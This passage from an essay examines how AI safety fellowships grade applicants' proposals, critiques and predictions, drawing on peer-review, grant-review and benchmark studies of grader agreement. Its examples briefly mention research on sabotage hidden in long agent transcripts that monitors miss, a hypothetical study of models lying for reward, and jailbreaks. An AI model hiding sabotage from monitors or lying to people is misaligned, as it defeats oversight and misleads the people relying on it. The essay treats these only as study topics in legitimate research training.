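With only 19 human ideas, though, the 95% confidence interval around the overall correlation of 0.16 runs from about −0.3 to 0.6, so reviewers may have predicted outcomes fairly well or not at all. Reviewers also disagree with one another, which lowers the correlation even if outcomes are predictable. Fellowship applicants vary more than the experts who wrote the human ideas, so graders may find it easier to separate the good from the bad.

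The reviewers' comments help explain the changes. Before the ideas were carried out, many reviewers assumed that the method would succeed and scored it accordingly. One wrote, "This is pretty hard to predict." Afterwards they commented much more on results, weak comparisons and missing analysis. Some ideas also included plans that were hard to carry out. One AI idea about adapting answers to different cultures got credit for planning to have native speakers judge the results. The person carrying it out used a language model instead, and a reviewer then criticized the lack of human evaluation. Six of the 24 AI ideas lost a planned human evaluation in this way, and none of the human ideas did. Leaving those six out didn't change the main findings.

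An applicant can make a proposal more exciting by promising expert raters or data that may not exist. Asking for the cheapest useful experiment and a plan for the first week makes such promises easier to spot. It also gives graders something else to judge when they can't predict whether the idea will work, since a candidate can reason well about a project that fails.

### When the mentor supplies the project

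Many fellows never work on an idea of their own. MATS's page for its Empirical track describes a monitoring and control stream where fellows work in teams on projects from a predefined list, and the mentor tells them they "should not expect to work on" their own research idea. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, assigns projects by default but will listen to pitches. Anthropic's mentors present projects at the start of the program, and fellows can also pitch their own.

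If the mentor has already chosen the problem, testing whether applicants can find one seems wasteful. It could also exclude good experimenters who are new to the field.

People usually reply that a project contains many smaller choices. The mentor with the predefined list still expects fellows to run experiments and decide low-level details fairly independently. The stream on cybersecurity benchmarks offers "significant tactical freedom" within the assigned direction. The track's general requirements also include research taste.

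Suppose a mentor assigns the project on long transcripts, and the fellow finds that the detection rate falls from 70% to 50%. The fellow could move the sabotage to the end of the transcript to test whether monitors lose track of early steps, or spread it over more steps to test whether its share of the text matters. Choosing between these experiments takes the same kind of reasoning as writing a good hypothesis in a proposal.

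How far the reply holds depends on whether people who are good at one of these tasks are also good at the other, and older tests give mixed evidence. Frederiksen and Ward found that the average quality of students' hypotheses correlated at only 0.06 with the average quality of their solutions to methodological problems. The correlation between criticizing proposals and solving methodological problems was much higher, at 0.63. These are rough estimates because no student took all the items, and one of the correlations for the number of ideas came out at 1.03, above the possible maximum of 1. In Sternberg and Sternberg's work, the correlation between generating hypotheses and designing experiments was 0.09 in one study and 0.34 in the other.

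On these figures, skill at suggesting explanations only weakly predicts skill at planning experiments, so mentors who supply the project have reason to test planning directly. They could describe the fall from 70% to 50% and ask, "What would you run next, and what would you conclude from each possible result?" Candidates wouldn't need to bring an idea, and mentors could compare their answers to the same problem.

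## What can a critique or a prediction show?

A grader has no answer key for a research proposal. In *TASTE*, a test of judgment about AI safety proposals, Baig, Joren and Benton counted an answer as right if it matched an experienced researcher's preference, because they had no other way to establish which proposal was better.

A mentor who asks for a critique or a prediction can know the answer in advance. The mentor can write a mistake into the description of a study and see which candidates find it, or ask them to predict the result of an experiment that someone has already run. Graders who disagree about what makes research valuable can still agree on whether a candidate found the mistake.

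Many of the critique questions that programs have used lack a planted mistake or an answer key. Evan Hubinger asked applicants which argument in his paper was most likely to be wrong, and other questions let candidates choose the paper. Graders have to judge answers to such questions much as they judge proposals.

To write a good critique, a candidate has to notice a fault, judge whether it threatens the conclusion, and think of an experiment that would test the objection. Someone can be good at noticing faults but have little sense of which ones matter.

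### Two critiques of the same abstract

Suppose a program gives candidates this invented abstract and asks what is wrong with the study:

> We tested whether language models become more honest as they get larger. Our 12 models had between 1 billion and 400 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. We asked each model 300 questions that it could answer correctly and offered it a reward for giving a false answer. The four smallest models, all released in 2022 or 2023, lied 38% of the time. The four largest, all released in 2025, lied 11% of the time. We conclude that honesty increases with size, and that developers can expect models to lie less as they grow.

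One candidate writes:

> The study covers only 12 models and 300 questions. All the questions seem to be in English. There are no confidence intervals. A reward is only one reason to lie, and the authors should also have tried threats. They don't explain how they decided that an answer was a lie.

Another writes:

> The large models are also the newest ones, and developers have probably trained recent models more heavily for honesty. That training could explain the whole gap. If it does, a large model without the training might lie as often as a small one, and developers can't rely on size to make models honest. I would compare models of different sizes from one family, released together and trained in the same way. If the larger ones still lie less, my objection is wrong. If the gap disappears, the authors attributed an effect of training to size.

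Nearly all the criticisms in the first answer are fair, but the study's conclusion still holds. With 1,200 answers from each group of four models, random variation between answers would rarely produce a gap of more than four percentage points, and the actual gap is 27 points. Using threats or other languages would make the study broader, but the candidate gives no reason to expect a different result.

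The candidate noticed that the paper left out a detail about how it identified lies, but didn't see why this mattered. The complaint could have become a serious objection, because larger models may mislead people with half-truths that the paper didn't count as lies, which would make those models look more honest than they are.

The second candidate found the flaw that the question-writer planted, explained which part of the conclusion it undermines, and described an experiment that could prove the objection wrong. A third candidate might argue that large models behave well because they are better at recognizing a test. That flaw is just as serious, but nobody planted it, and a grader who only checked answers against the key would mark the answer wrong, so someone who knows the subject still has to read the answers.

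If graders gave a point for each valid fault, the first candidate would beat the second by five points to one. Asking for the single most serious objection avoids this. Asking for an experiment also exposes weak objections. The candidate who complained about English would have to propose translating the questions, and would struggle to explain why models should lie more in another language.

### How many planted errors do reviewers find?

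Godlee, Gale and Martyn tested how well a medical journal's experienced reviewers notice faults (Peer Review Congress, *1997 Abstracts*). They added eight weaknesses to an accepted paper and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on a median of two weaknesses, and none commented on more than five.

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues sent an invented paper to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal. The reviewers found about a third of its ten major errors, and 68% of them did not realize that the results failed to support the conclusions. The second figure is more worrying for someone selecting candidates, because it concerns whether reviewers saw how the errors affected the paper's conclusions.

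In the largest of these studies, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each paper contained nine major errors and five minor ones. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33% of the nine.

Of the nine errors, reviewers most often found biased randomization, meaning that the researchers had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejecting a paper identified it, compared with less than 40% of the other reviewers. Many experienced people therefore missed even the easiest error to find.

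Applicants may do better than these journal reviewers, who have other work to do and may stop looking once they have enough reasons to reject a paper. Applicants know there is something to find and have more to gain by finding it. But the results suggest that a candidate who misses one planted flaw may still be a good critic.

Suppose 60% of strong candidates and 40% of weak ones find a certain flaw. If the pool contains equal numbers of each, someone who finds it has a 60% chance of being strong, up from 50% before the test. A program would learn much more from testing candidates on several flaws of different kinds.

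Planted errors can still reveal differences between people. *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on academic publishing, gives the standard deviation in Schroter and colleagues' study as 1.9 errors, with an average of 2.58. If every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of spotting each error, the standard deviation would have been about 1.4. Chance therefore accounts for only about half of the variance. The rest must come from differences between reviewers, though some of these may be differences in effort.

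Credentials don't seem to explain the differences. Also at the 1997 congress, Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues compared reviewers' characteristics with the quality of their reviews in 286 pairs of reviews. They found no detectable effect of having a doctorate, holding a senior position or refereeing more papers each year. Training in epidemiology or statistics did help, by a quarter of a standard deviation. The overview *Peer Review* cites a later study by Callaham and Tercier in which no type of formal training or experience predicted how well reviewers performed. This is encouraging for programs that want to find able people with short résumés.

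Coaching has small effects too. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) found that reviewers who had attended a workshop or worked through a training package caught about three major errors each, compared with 2.13 in an untrained group. Six months later the advantage had gone. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve people's ability to detect errors. Applicants who practice on a few papers the week before a deadline may gain something, but probably not enough to change the ranking of candidates much.

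Three short critiques of different studies should tell a program more about a candidate than one, judging by ratings of peer reviews. Callaham and Waeckerle reported at the 1997 congress that 33 editors had rated 2,220 reviews by 526 reviewers on a five-point scale. After allowing for differences between editors and manuscripts, the correlation between ratings of reviews by the same reviewer was 0.41. By the standard formula for combining measurements, the average rating of three reviews would have a reliability of 3 × 0.41 / (1 + 2 × 0.41), or about 0.68, where 1 is perfect.

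### How experts rate an argument

The medical studies had an answer key because the researchers had planted the errors. There is no answer key for an argument about, say, whether a research agenda can succeed. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, tried to rate critiques of such arguments, collecting 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects including AI safety, ethics, decision theory and politics. They argue that people can agree on how good an objection is even when they can't agree on who is right.

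Their rubric has seven scores between 0 and 1, of which these matter most for a critique question:

| Score | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | If the claims under attack were false, how much of the argument would collapse? |
| Strength | How far does the critique succeed in refuting those claims? |
| Correctness | How much of what the critic wrote is true? |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader work out what the objection is? |
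| Overall | How good is the critique, all things considered? |

Raters multiply a critique's strength by its centrality, then adjust the product for insight, clarity, errors and padding to get the overall score. A product of 0.25 means that the critique refutes about a quarter of the argument. Correctness has much less influence, and an entirely true critique can score close to zero because the point it disputes is unimportant. The list of faults in the honesty study would probably score close to zero for the same reason.

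The second candidate's answer would get a centrality score close to 1, because the whole conclusion depends on size causing honesty. Its strength is harder to judge. The candidate shows that the data don't support the conclusion, but doesn't show that the conclusion is false. Cooper and colleagues generally give more credit for reasons to think a claim is false, and they usually give none for a general complaint such as "the position does not justify its claims".

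One of their examples shows how similar a bad critique can look to a good one. The argument being critiqued is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One critic objected that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, because the premise only states a fact about what somebody believes. Another critic pointed out that the second premise is the moral one, since anyone who accepts it accepts that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The same raters gave this critique between 0.95 and 1. Both critics chose the right target and wrote clearly, but only the second correctly identified where the moral claim entered.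 Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave the first critique 0.9, so a hurried grader might well make the same mistake.

A correct critique can also get a middling score. Cooper and colleagues include a text that argues for approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like. One of its arguments is that voters can be honest without thinking about strategy. A critic explained that a voter who likes two candidates almost equally still has to think strategically about whether to vote for both. This undermines that argument but doesn't affect the others. Four raters gave the critique at least 0.96 for correctness but only 0.27 to 0.35 overall.

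To test how much the scores depended on the rater, four people separately rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements. By the end, they were within 0.3 of one another on all but a few critiques where they had started far apart. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critic's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the argument was. This suggests that a mentor may be able to fairly grade a critique of their own research agenda.

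Three large disagreements remained, including one about whether being poor makes people less free or only less able to use their freedom. A critic compared someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that it would be strange to call only one of them unfree to walk. The overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how convincing each rater found the comparison. Initial disagreements more often arose because raters read the text or the critique differently. A program can prevent some of these differences by stating the conclusion it wants candidates to attack.

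The dataset is strong evidence about what careful raters value but weaker evidence about how reliable ratings are in general. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, so the scores largely reflect one person's standards. Rating each short text took 5 to 15 minutes, before any discussion. At ten minutes each, grading one critique from each of 2,000 applicants would take more than 330 hours.

None of these studies tested whether people can design an experiment that would settle an objection. The nearest evidence comes from Frederiksen and Ward, who found a fairly close link between criticizing proposals and solving methodological problems.

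### Scoring a prediction

A program can grade predictions without judging anyone's writing. If candidates give probabilities, the usual method is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better. Suppose a candidate says there is a 70% chance that a model will refuse most dangerous requests in Swahili. If the model does, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. Someone who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

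Squaring the difference gives people a reason to report what they believe. A candidate who thinks the chance is 70% and says so can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for claiming certainty. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. If programs used the plain difference instead, the same candidate would do best by claiming certainty.

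Competition for places weakens this incentive. Suppose a candidate answers five questions and thinks the likelier answer to each has a 70% chance of being right. If they report 70% each time, their average score can't be better than 0.09. If they claim certainty on all five, they have a 17% chance of a perfect score (0.7 to the fifth power), but will usually score worse than if they had been honest. When a program takes only the top few scorers out of hundreds, claiming certainty gives the candidate a better chance of getting in. Programs can reduce this problem by using the scores only to remove the worst forecasters, or by asking many more questions.

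### Why a few questions say little

Most people who are good at predicting experiments are probably only somewhat better than chance, and it takes many questions to detect a small advantage. Suppose a forecaster answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly on average, and a guesser answers 50% correctly. On a ten-question test, the forecaster has a 38% chance of getting at least seven right, and the guesser has a 17% chance. The guesser will outscore the forecaster about a quarter of the time.

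A program might want a pass mark that only 5% of guessers reach but 80% of such forecasters do. This would take about 150 questions. On average, the guesser would get 75 right and the forecaster 90, with the pass mark at about 85. The number depends heavily on how good the forecaster is:

| Forecaster's accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | about 620 |
| 60% | about 150 |
| 70% | about 37 |
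| 80% | about 15 |

A fellowship could not fit 150 questions about experiments on its application form, but it could learn more from each question by asking for numbers. If the true refusal rate is 60%, an estimate of 55% is much closer than an estimate of 95%, but a yes-or-no question may score them the same. Candidates can also explain their reasoning. A candidate who asks how the researchers scored confused replies, which are neither refusals nor useful answers, has thought about what the experiment measured. But the program is then judging written arguments again, and it loses much of the benefit of having an answer key.

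### Can experts predict research results?

A prediction question works only if good researchers do better on it than other people. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of published ideas. A pair might be two methods for getting a model to break its rules, and the task was to say which worked better on a set of standard tests. The published results gave the correct answer.

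Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers who study language, five for each of five topics, and gave them 45 pairs. The researchers had published an average of 18.6 papers and spent about nine minutes on each prediction. The majority vote of the five experts on each pair was right for 22 of the 45 (48.9%). Counting only the best expert for each topic raised the figure to 60.0%, but that overstates their ability, because Wen and colleagues picked the best experts by their results on these same questions.

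With only 45 pairs, the 95% confidence interval around 48.9% runs from about 34% to 64%, so the experts may have had an advantage over guessing that was too small to show up in a test this short. They had hardly any shared view of which ideas would work. Their individual predictions agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's toss counts toward the majority.

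A system built on the language model GPT-4.1 got 29 of the same 45 pairs right (64.4%). On the full set of 1,585 pairs, GPT-4.1 did no better than chance without special training, but got 77% right after training on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), by researchers at Amazon and four universities, reports a similar result from more than 2,600 experimental records. Giving models knowledge from earlier experiments improved their predictions about new changes in the same setting, and often helped more than switching models or letting them reason longer.

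If people learn to predict in the same way, a prediction question mostly rewards candidates who have seen many results of the same type. That is more useful to a mentor who wants experience with a particular kind of experiment than to a program looking for talented newcomers.

Evidence from economics suggests that newcomers may not be far behind experts at predicting results. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results: Who Knows What?*, asked 208 academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at a simple typing task under 15 incentives. Students and online workers were asked to forecast the same results. The experts' estimates were closer on average, but the experts were no better at ranking the incentives by effectiveness. Experts who were more senior, more cited or working in a relevant field were not more accurate than other experts.

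The average of the experts' forecasts also beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Much of its accuracy comes from cancelling out individual mistakes, so it is useful for predicting an experiment's result but less useful for selecting individuals. However, the typing task needed no technical knowledge, and outsiders would probably do much worse at predicting how a change in training will affect a model.

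Before using a prediction question, a program could give it to its current fellows, its mentors and some people outside the field. If the mentors do no better than the others, the question doesn't measure research skill.

### When the result is already public

When an experiment's result is already known, the program can check a candidate's prediction against it, but candidates who have read the paper or searched for it can answer without any skill at prediction. For a question about refusals in Swahili, a few minutes of searching would probably turn up similar tests. Asking for an explanation doesn't solve the problem, because candidates can invent good reasons for a result once they know it.

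Wen and colleagues took several precautions against this. At least one idea in each test pair was published after June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended, and the system could search only for papers from before that date. They instructed the model that summarized the ideas to leave out the results. They also asked the human experts whether they had read either idea, and discarded three predictions by people who had read both. An applicant competing for a place has less reason to be honest about what they have read than a researcher earning a fixed fee.

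Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons from Si and colleagues' work, in which researchers had carried out unpublished ideas. It got 21 of the 33 right (63.6%), and guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time. Even this small test required people to carry out every project.

Programs are in a better position because their mentors already run experiments and could ask applicants to predict an unpublished result. This works only until an applicant shares the question or the paper comes out. Failed experiments are especially useful. Papers mostly describe methods that worked, so a candidate can do well on published results just by predicting that the new method works. A candidate who does that would get questions about a mentor's failed experiments wrong.

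Critique questions have a similar weakness. Candidates can find an error that a mentor planted in a published paper by comparing it with the original, and they may find an unaltered paper's faults in other people's reviews and comments. An invented abstract avoids both problems, and a mentor can write a new one for each round in about an hour.

An application could also ask candidates to predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet. MATS now leaves about two months between its first deadline and its offers. In that time, a mentor could collect predictions, run a small experiment and score the predictions before ranking anyone. Nobody could look up the answer, and a mentor who also predicted the wrong result would learn something about the question.

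## How are the answers graded, and do graders agree?

Grading proposals and critiques takes judgment, whereas a formula can score predictions. AI safety programs grade proposals and critiques in three ways, all of which MATS has used. Mentors read answers and choose people who seem to fit their projects, groups of people score written work against a rubric, and language models do the same scoring automatically.

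### Mentors, scorers and models

A mentor who reads for fit doesn't need a score sheet. Neel Nanda runs a MATS stream on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, he writes that his ideal application teaches him something new. He wants applicants to pick a hypothesis, collect evidence for and against it, and write up the results clearly. Applicants can tell from this what to aim for, but only Nanda can judge whether an application taught him something.

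Mentors also consider an applicant's background. The candidate who had nine interviews in a week concluded in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* that AI safety research experience matters "a fair bit", especially if it is close to the mentor's interests. A mentor may therefore prefer someone with a weaker answer who has already worked on a similar problem.

According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, former fellows marked the research plans that fellows wrote during the program out of 100, and the median was 76. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares plan scores with mentors' ratings of the same fellows in three later cohorts. The rank correlation was 0.23 in cohort 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0, so in the last cohort a fellow's plan score was almost no help in predicting the mentor's rating. Some difference is natural, because the reviewers were judging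 a plan and the mentors were judging a person's work.

Adding criteria to a rubric doesn't always add information. Mentors rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and alignment with the program's mission. In MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60–69% of the variation in these ratings, depending on the cohort. This may be a halo effect, where a grader's good opinion of one quality raises the grades for the others, but good researchers may also know more about AI safety. MATS also found a correlation of 0.64 between the two parts of the research-taste test. Having different people grade each part would show how much of the correlation comes from the grader.

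In summer 2026, language models did most of the scoring, and their grades produced the composite score. The policy tracks had their own rubric, in which MATS adjusted the research-skills grade for relevance to policy and to technical work. Answers to the policy writing test received a numerical grade and a generated explanation. An explanation makes a grade easier to check, though a model can write a plausible explanation for a bad grade.

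Baig and colleagues published two five-point scales with TASTE. Human graders used one, and the other was in the instructions for a language model that picked out the better proposals while the researchers were preparing the test.

| Score | Scale for human graders | Scale for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | An idea at the level of a full-time, experienced alignment researcher | Clearly promising, with a plan that teaches the reader something about the problem |
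| 4 | A fellow's idea on a good day | A specific insight into what makes the problem hard |
| 3 | Something a fellow might pitch over lunch | A reasonable direction with a generic plan |
| 2 | Surprisingly good for a language model, but weak for a person | The right area, but not concrete |
| 1 | A typical language model's idea | Incoherent, off the question or not a real project |

A grader using the human scale has to know what fellows and language models usually suggest. The model's scale describes the proposal itself, so someone who hasn't met many fellows would find it easier to use.

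Two graders could agree about every detail of the proposal to test monitors on long transcripts and still score it differently. On the human scale, a grader might give it a 3 because a fellow could easily suggest it over lunch. On the model's scale, it would get a 3 if the grader found the padding method generic, or a 4 if the grader thought measuring false alarms showed real understanding.

Baig and colleagues also told the human graders to mark down an idea that a well-known public paper had already carried out, but not an idea that used the wrong model or dataset, which is easy to fix later. Graders had to ignore how closely a proposal answered its question, because all the proposals answered well enough.

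### How often ten safety researchers agreed

For TASTE, Baig and colleagues recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals of about 250 words, three for each of 45 questions. One question asked for research to help anticipate attacks that a safety test had missed.

Four researchers graded each proposal independently, spending about six minutes on each, and rated their confidence for each question as weak, medium or strong. They then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements for about 12 minutes per question, after which everyone could revise their scores.

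Baig and colleagues compared each grader's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, because partners can persuade each other without moving closer to what other experts think. The table shows how often the graders agreed, where 50% is chance. The confidence level is the first grader's, and the people in the other pair could have any level of confidence.

| First grader's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
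|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Across all judgments, experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, and discussing the proposals didn't help. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when someone still felt strongly after the discussion.

Discussion may have helped people work out which of their opinions to trust, since agreement was 57% when Baig and colleagues averaged partners' earlier scores. But the 68% agreement rate comes from only 58 comparisons, about a fifth of the total. Even if these were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 80%. One researcher supplied 30 of the 58, and that person's agreement rate was 62%.

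A program can't filter out the answers that no grader feels sure about, because it has to decide on every applicant. It could send each answer to someone who knows the topic well, which might give it more judgments that graders are confident in.

Graders agreed more often when the first grader's scores for the two proposals were at least two points apart. Among the confident judgments after discussion, agreement rose from 68% to 83% under this condition, though only 18 comparisons met it. For proposals that answered different questions, agreement rose from 64% to 79%, based on 135 comparisons.

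The final benchmark has 92 pairs that passed these filters, and Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agree on 77% of them. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and excluding them lowers the estimate to about 70%. The 77% figure is useful for judging how well models do on the same pairs, but it would greatly overestimate how often two mentors agree about two ordinary applications.

### Why the graders disagreed

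Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions, and a language model summarized 129 disagreements and sorted them by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what experiments would find or how AI will behave | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One grader misread the proposal | 17% |
| One grader didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
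| Both graders found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

(Tractability means how feasible the project is.) The shares are approximate, because a model created the categories as well as sorting the cases.

Misreadings, confusing text, missing knowledge and unclear questions add up to 37%. Programs can reduce these with more reading time, a limit on jargon and graders who know the area. A second reader would also catch some mistakes.

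The two largest causes of disagreement are harder to remove. One grader may expect current monitors to handle long transcripts easily, and so think a proposed experiment will find nothing. Another may expect the monitors to miss half the sabotage, and think the same experiment could change how companies oversee their systems. Both have read the proposal correctly, and they won't know who is right until somebody runs the experiment.

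In one recorded discussion, a researcher preferred a simple proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) leave detectable traces. She thought it was a sensible first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty and preferred a different idea. By the end, she gave both proposals a 3 but still ranked the jailbreak one first, and he still put the other slightly ahead.

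A program could reduce this kind of disagreement by telling graders how much novelty should count. The grades would then depend more on the program's choice of weights, which applicants would deserve to know.

### How many graders would a program need?

If graders rarely agree, a program can average several graders' scores so that their errors partly cancel out. A simple model can roughly estimate how many graders the program would need.

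Assume that each score is the proposal's quality plus a random error. Quality and errors follow normal distributions, all graders make errors of the same typical size, and one grader's errors are unrelated to another's. Let *r* be the correlation between two graders' scores. When both graders compare the same two proposals, the differences in their scores also have correlation *r*, and the chance that both prefer the same proposal is:

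Agreement rate = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

If *r* is 0, the graders agree half the time, and if it is 1, they always agree. Solving for *r* gives:

*r* = sin(π × (agreement rate − 1/2))

An agreement rate of 53% therefore implies a correlation of about 0.09, and 68% implies about 0.54.

The formula used earlier to combine ratings of peer reviews is called the Spearman-Brown formula. For *k* graders, it gives the correlation between their average score and the average from another group of the same size:

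Reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A common target is 0.7. The number of graders needed is then (0.7/0.3) × (1 − *r*)/*r*:

| Agreement rate | Correlation between two graders | Graders needed for reliability of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (all judgments before discussion) | 0.09 | about 22 |
| 59% (strong confidence before discussion) | 0.28 | about 6 |
| 68% (strong confidence after discussion) | 0.54 | about 2 |

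Two graders who each pick a top ten from the same 100 applications would share only one or two names if their scores had a correlation of 0.09, barely more than the one expected by chance. With a correlation of 0.54, they would share three or four. Even at a reliability of 0.7, two separate panels would disagree on which applicant is better in one in four randomly chosen pairs.

At TASTE's pace, 22 people would need 1,760 hours in total to grade 800 answers. Two people would need about 270 hours to grade the same answers and discuss them, but they would reach 0.7 only if they were as consistent as the confident graders, and most judgments in TASTE weren't confident.

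These estimates are very uncertain. Given sampling error alone, the 53% case could need as few as about seven graders, or no number might be enough. The 68% case could need anywhere from one to ten. The model also ignores ties and treats a five-point scale as continuous. The 68% figure measures how often a confident grader agrees with people of any confidence level, so two confident graders might agree more often.

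The weakest assumption may be that graders' errors are independent. Safety researchers read the same papers and may make the same mistakes, which averaging their scores doesn't remove. A panel of 22 would give a stable estimate of which ideas researchers like, but those ideas might still fail. In Si and colleagues' experiment, reviewers could hardly tell in advance which ideas would work.

### Why real applications may be easier to grade

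The correlation between graders depends on how much the proposals differ in quality, as well as on how accurately the graders score them. In a simple model, it equals the variance in quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and grading error. If the proposals are all about equally good, even careful graders will disagree about their order.

TASTE's proposals were probably quite similar in quality. One model wrote 80 proposals for each question, and Baig and colleagues used models to cut these to three and polish them. As a result, 72% of the scores that researchers gave were 2 or 3.

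Real applicants range from doctoral students with several papers to people who have barely heard of the topic. If the standard deviation of quality were twice as large as in TASTE, with the same grading errors, the correlation would rise from 0.09 to 0.29 and about six graders would be enough. If it were three times as large, two or three graders would be enough. Nobody has measured how much larger the spread is.

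Much of that extra variation is at the bottom, though. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer grant applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap arises because the fundable range of scores was narrow, so a small difference could take an application out of it. More expert reviewers did not agree more often.

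*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a similar pattern in studies of US medical grants. Reviewers' scores identified the top 2% but barely predicted success within the rest of the top 20%, where funders usually set the cutoff. MATS accepts about 4–7% of applicants, so its graders should agree easily on who is clearly unsuitable but much less easily on who gets the last places.

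### What happens in grant review

Grant reviewers do a similar job to fellowship graders and have been studied for much longer. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications and found no agreement about quality. The outcome of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

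One reason was that reviewers used the scale differently. *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) quotes a member of the team, who explained that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. In a fellowship, this would hurt applicants who got a strict grader. A program can avoid this by having each grader rank a batch of answers that overlaps with other graders' batches.

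Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so another panel would have reached a different consensus. In TASTE, discussion within a pair of graders also brought them no closer to the other pair overall, so a program shouldn't take agreement between two mentors who have just talked as evidence that they are right.

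Other funders have had somewhat better results. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. The reliability of scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.65 on average across the funders. The paper also lists earlier single-reviewer estimates of 0.17 to 0.37, which the formula above converts to agreement on about 55–62% of pairs. TASTE's 53% is therefore low, but not far from what grant reviewers achieve with longer documents.

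Choosing better graders might not help much. Hesselberg and colleagues found that only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers, such as some regularly scoring further from their colleagues than others. Subject experts disagreed slightly more than general panel members, and reviewers who had to study an application in depth disagreed slightly less. Hesselberg and colleagues think clearer criteria and more structured forms would help more, but only by a small amount.

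### Can language models do the grading?

Baig and colleagues gave 19 models the 92 pairs and the human graders' rubric, and asked them to predict which proposal in each pair the researcher preferred. Accuracy ranged from 41% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, compared with the estimated 77% for researchers.

The ranking of models means little. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%. The 19 models' scores averaged 52% with a standard deviation of about five points, which is what guessing would produce. The best of 19 guessers would typically score around 60%.

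The models show some signs of real ability. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 66% when it was also given examples of researchers' past judgments. But Anthropic's Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41% with examples. Models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

Baig and colleagues found two biases that would affect applicants. First, swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' estimated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. A program can show each pair in both orders and average the results, but the models that were more sensitive to order still tended to be less accurate.

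Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on this, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Hiding the question improved the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points on the same-question pairs, though there were only 18 of them. Applicants to a stream often answer the same question, so a model grader may favor people who repeat its wording over people who develop it into something useful. This would matter less to a mentor who wants a direct answer.

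Baig and colleagues also asked five models to compare each pair separately for importance, tractability and novelty. The models' overall preferences closely followed their importance ratings, which were only weakly related to researchers' preferences. The models' novelty ratings matched researchers' preferences better, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly affected the models' overall preferences. A model might therefore be more useful to a mentor for judging whether an idea is new than for giving an overall grade.

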